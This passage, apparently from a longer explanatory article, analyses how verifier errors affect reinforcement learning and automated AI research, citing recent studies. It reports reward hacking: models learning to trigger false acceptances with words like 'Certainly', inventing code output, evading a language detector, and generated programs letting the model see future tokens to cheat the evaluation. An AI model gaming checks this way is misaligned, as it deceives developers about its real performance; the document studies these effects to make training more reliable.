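Experiments put many more bad examples into the training data. In the earlier example, where one idea in ten lowers the loss by one noise floor and each program runs once, only 14 per cent of the accepted ideas are real improvements. Fine-tuning on all the accepted ideas would mostly teach the model to propose useless ones.

It would still be a small improvement, because 14 per cent is more than 10. Suppose the fine-tuned model proposes good and useless ideas in the same proportions as its training data, and the system tests its new ideas the same way. Each round then multiplies the odds that an idea is good by about 1.5. The share of good ideas rises to 47 per cent after five rounds and 88 per cent after ten. With the 16-run significance test, the share would reach 78 per cent after one round.

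This calculation assumes that all useless ideas are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the original proposals are of a useless kind that passes 80 per cent of the time, while good ideas pass 76 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, these useless ideas make up 13 per cent of the proposals, and if the process continues they eventually outnumber the good ones.

### How errors weaken a pass/fail reward

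The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 if an idea is good and 0 if it is not, a the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate. Assume that neither rate depends on the idea in any other way. A good idea then passes with probability 1 − b and a bad one with probability a, so

expected reward = (1 − b)R + a(1 − R) = a + (1 − a − b)R.

Every idea receives the constant a, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. This leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. The table shows this factor for several verifiers. The two experimental tests assume a gain of one noise floor, as in the earlier example.

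| Verifier | a | b | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker that times out on 30% of correct proofs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 per cent test with 16 runs per method | 0.025 | 0.19 | 0.785 |
| One run per method, accept if better | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Accepts 90% of ideas regardless of quality | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

When a + b = 1, good and bad ideas earn the same reward on average, so the model learns nothing about quality. When a + b > 1, bad ideas earn more, so training makes them more common. A proxy run could cause this reversal for ideas that help small models but harm large ones.

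Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for training over time. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their simplest model of GRPO is

dp/dt = −η(1 − a − b) p²(1 − p)²/σ(p),

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as 1 − a − b is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise affects only how quickly. False rejections particularly slow the final stage. Late in training, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t if there are any false rejections, and to 1/t² if there are none. The model has to give a right answer occasionally for any of this to happen, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

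### Random noise and systematic preferences

A research system can also use the score itself as the reward. Suppose a model proposes a certain kind of change 1,000 times, each change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, and the noise floor is 0.008. The gain is too small to detect in a single run. But averaging over 1,000 runs reduces the random error to about 0.00025, so training can pick up the gain. Noise in a shared baseline run has no effect, because it shifts every score in the group by the same amount and GRPO subtracts the group's average.

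Suppose another kind of change lowers the loss by 0.002 in small runs but does nothing in the target run. More samples only make this false advantage look more certain, and the model learns to prefer the useless change to the useful one. In an ordinary search, developers can drop an idea that fails in a larger run. But after training, the preference is in the model's weights and affects its later proposals.

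Random noise doesn't always cancel when the system filters ideas by a cutoff. Suppose two kinds of useless change have the same average score, but one makes training twice as variable. If the cutoff is two noise floors above the baseline's known average, the ordinary kind passes about 2 per cent of the time and the more variable kind about 16 per cent. The fine-tuned model would therefore learn to propose changes that make training less stable.

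### Tests with random errors

Researchers have tested these predictions mostly in mathematics and programming, where they can compare a faulty verifier with a much more reliable one. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added random errors to the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative, as their theory predicts.

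Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much verifier errors reduce performance when training is limited. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With no errors added, the average score late in training was 89.0 per cent. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that baseline at error rates up to 20 per cent, but was 2 points lower at 30 per cent and substantially lower at 40 per cent. The 95% interval for the change at a 20 per cent error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the researchers say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

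The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate. The best score was 90.0 per cent without errors. With 10 per cent of results reversed, it averaged 89.1 per cent when the errors affected whole groups and 85.4 per cent when they affected each unit test separately. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage Aᵢ into −Aᵢ, so at a 10 per cent error rate the average advantage is still 80 per cent of the correct one. Separate errors also change the order of answers within a group. Only two runs used separate errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

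Researchers disagree about how much noise is tolerable. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lv and colleagues found little loss with up to 40 per cent of verdicts reversed at random, while other work found more harm. Differences in the length of training may explain part of the disagreement. At 40 per cent, 1 − a − b is only 0.2, so the model should learn much more slowly, even if it would eventually reach the same level as it would without noise, and an experiment with a fixed number of steps may end before then.

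The title of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests the opposite of Plesner and colleagues' conclusion. According to Egashira and colleagues, it reports that training no longer helps when random answers replace the correct ones in the answer key, and helps less when the replacements are another model's wrong answers. The first result fits the formula, because a right answer is no more likely than a wrong one to match a random key, so a + b is about 1.

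### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same formula to correct the reward. If r is the verdict, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

(r − a)/(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.14 for a rejection, so good answers average 1 and bad ones average 0. GRPO's usual normalization would undo this correction because it removes any shift or rescaling applied to all rewards, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected reward directly in the update.

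Their other correction, which needs only b, gives an accepted answer a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of b − 1. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Good answers then average 0 and bad ones −0.7, which pushes the model in the right direction.

Cai and colleagues also tested real verifiers on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected some correct answers because of how the model wrote them. A small language model rechecked some of the rejections to estimate b. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

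| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Language model as judge | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| Rule-based checker, with rechecks and correction | 43.1% | 17.3% |

The correction helped, but using the checker instead of the language model as the judge helped more. When the language model was the judge, Llama ended up worse than before training.

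In another experiment, the false-rejection rate was 5 per cent for some answer formats and 45 per cent for others, while the false-acceptance rate was always 20 per cent. The factor 1 − a − b was at least 0.35 for every format, so the model should have improved according to the simple formula. Instead, its accuracy fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. With the two corrections it rose to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent, even though both assume constant error rates. A positive factor for every format therefore does not guarantee improvement when the error rates differ between formats.

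### When a model can learn the verifier's mistakes

Egashira and colleagues looked more closely at verifier errors that depend on the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers and introduced one kind of verifier error at a time. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
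| Randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers or rejects 50% of right ones | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

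The models could learn to avoid false rejections. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, training still worked, but more slowly. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

False acceptances did more damage because the models learned to trigger them. Once nearly every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did limited harm because a model could write it and still do the arithmetic correctly. Rewarding "python" encouraged the models to write code-like text and make up its output, which led to wrong answers.

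The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided rule taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

A test suite with real gaps did much less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two test suites for the same 250 programming problems, the original with about three tests per problem and an extended one with about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with each suite, using five seeds, and scored the resulting models on other problems with extended tests. The models trained with the extended suite scored only 0.2 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75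 points on the difference.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and judged the program to be wrong in 48 per cent of them. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the model made the same mistakes before training.

These results are compatible if the effect of wrong rewards depends on how easily a model can repeat the mistake that earned them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word earned a reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps with only one problem. Zhang's models were also small and the training short, so larger models might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests. A research system that always works on the same task would probably be closer to Egashira and colleagues' case, because if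 short runs favour a certain kind of change, the model can propose it every time.

### Training a model to propose research ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, applied reinforcement learning to research ideas. Some of them had earlier found that AI-written ideas lost their lead once human researchers carried them out. This time, a language model wrote the code for each idea, and an automated system ran it. The researchers built two environments:

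| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a 124-million-parameter model on web text | Fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics |
| Starting program | Adapted from the nanoGPT speedrun | GRPO |
| Time limit | 25 minutes | Fixed |
| GPUs per idea | 8 | 1 |
| Score | Validation loss | Highest validation accuracy during training |
| Baseline score | 3.255 | 48.0% |
| Reward | 1/loss | Accuracy |
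| Reward for a failed program | 0 | 0 |

For each idea, the language model wrote ten versions of the code change in parallel and revised any that did not fit the baseline code up to twice. The system ran the first version that fitted, so each score depended on one implementation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84 per cent of its own post-training ideas to run, but only 42 per cent of Sonnet's ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote the code.

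The environments also needed protection against cheating. During development, programs repeatedly made changes to the attention layers that let the model use future tokens. Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and, in the final test, gave the model the text one token at a time. They also kept the validation code for the mathematics task in a file that the system could not change.

Before training any model on the results, the researchers tried an evolutionary search, which keeps the proposing model's weights fixed. The first round consisted of new ideas. In later rounds, the model combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed new ones unlike a random sample of earlier ideas. The share of new ideas in these later rounds started at half and then fell. Each round had 80 ideas for pretraining or 50 for post-training.

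Within ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the pretraining loss to 3.141. In a rerun on eight H100s, its best program reached the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the baseline. The human record at the time was under 2.1 minutes. In the post-training environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4 per cent by the second round, compared with 68.8 per cent for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

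The pretraining loss fell by 0.114, about 80 times the noise floor in the speedrun, which is far too much to be luck. The lead over the best student is much less certain, because 69.4 per cent is the best of hundreds of scores, each of which was already the highest a program reached during training. Sonnet's winning idea also involved careful tuning of settings, so some of the 21-point gain over the baseline may be due to the baseline being poorly tuned.

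In one comparison using GPT-5, the search also did better than sampling independent ideas and keeping the best, with the same number of experiments. But only Opus kept improving as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early.

### Higher average rewards without better ideas

Si and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They gave it the baseline code, and it proposed improvements, 128 at a time for pretraining and 256 for post-training. Running all the pretraining ideas in parallel took 1,024 GPUs.

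The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of pretraining experiments, and from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of post-training experiments. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. The researchers care more about the best result than the average, since one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas.

The higher average reward doesn't necessarily mean that the working programs got better. Si and colleagues report that average pretraining loss fell from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, 0.194 and 0.246, which count failed programs as zero. A working program that only matches the baseline loss of 3.255 gets a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307. If every working program had received that reward, a rise in the share of working programs from 63 to 80 per cent would explain the whole improvement.

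The proposals also became less varied. In the first round, 51 of 128 pretraining ideas were one of two simple changes, either replacing one kind of normalization layer with another or averaging the weights of several checkpoints. By the end, 119 of 128 ideas were one of these two. The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often, and Si and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid them because they were more complicated.

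They therefore attribute the lack of better ideas to training that favoured ideas that were easy to implement and gave too little incentive to explore. They also mention that the original model may have lacked variety. They discuss noise separately, as a limitation of the system that writes the code. Many promising ideas failed because the system could not implement them, which made the reward a noisy measure of an idea's quality.

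Complicated ideas fail more often, so these failures are not random noise in the formula's sense, and repeating the experiments would not remove the preference for simple ideas. The pretraining reward also made this preference very strong. The best program from Opus's search would earn 0.318, only 0.011 more than the baseline, while a failure earns 0.307 less than the baseline. An idea that good would need to run successfully at least 96 per cent of the time to earn as much on average as a change that always works and matches the baseline. With the post-training reward, an idea as good as the best one from the search would need to work only 69 per cent of the time.

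Random variation between seeds was probably too small to matter for pretraining. A noise floor of 0.0014 in the loss, as in the speedrun, corresponds to about 0.00013 in the reward, which is roughly a hundredth of the gain from the best program.

A perfect verifier might not have preserved variety either. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, even without noise, when several kinds of answer are equally correct, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. Si and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt but no more likely, or even less likely, to succeed at least once in many attempts.

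The researchers tried three remedies in the post-training environment. Putting earlier ideas and their results into the prompt did not clearly help in the first rounds. A bonus for longer answers kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the proposals varied, but the reward rose no faster than before. They stopped all three trials early, so the remedies might have worked with more training.

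Si and colleagues did not test whether the ideas from either method help larger models or work on other datasets. They suggest that future systems could make such tests part of the reward. These tests might not be needed at every training step. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier at every tenth step largely fixed the cases in which accuracy had stalled, but the cases in which it had collapsed needed one at every second step. If a larger run takes 100 times the compute of a proxy run, using larger runs at every tenth step would make training take about 11 times as much compute, and the larger runs might still be much smaller than the target run.
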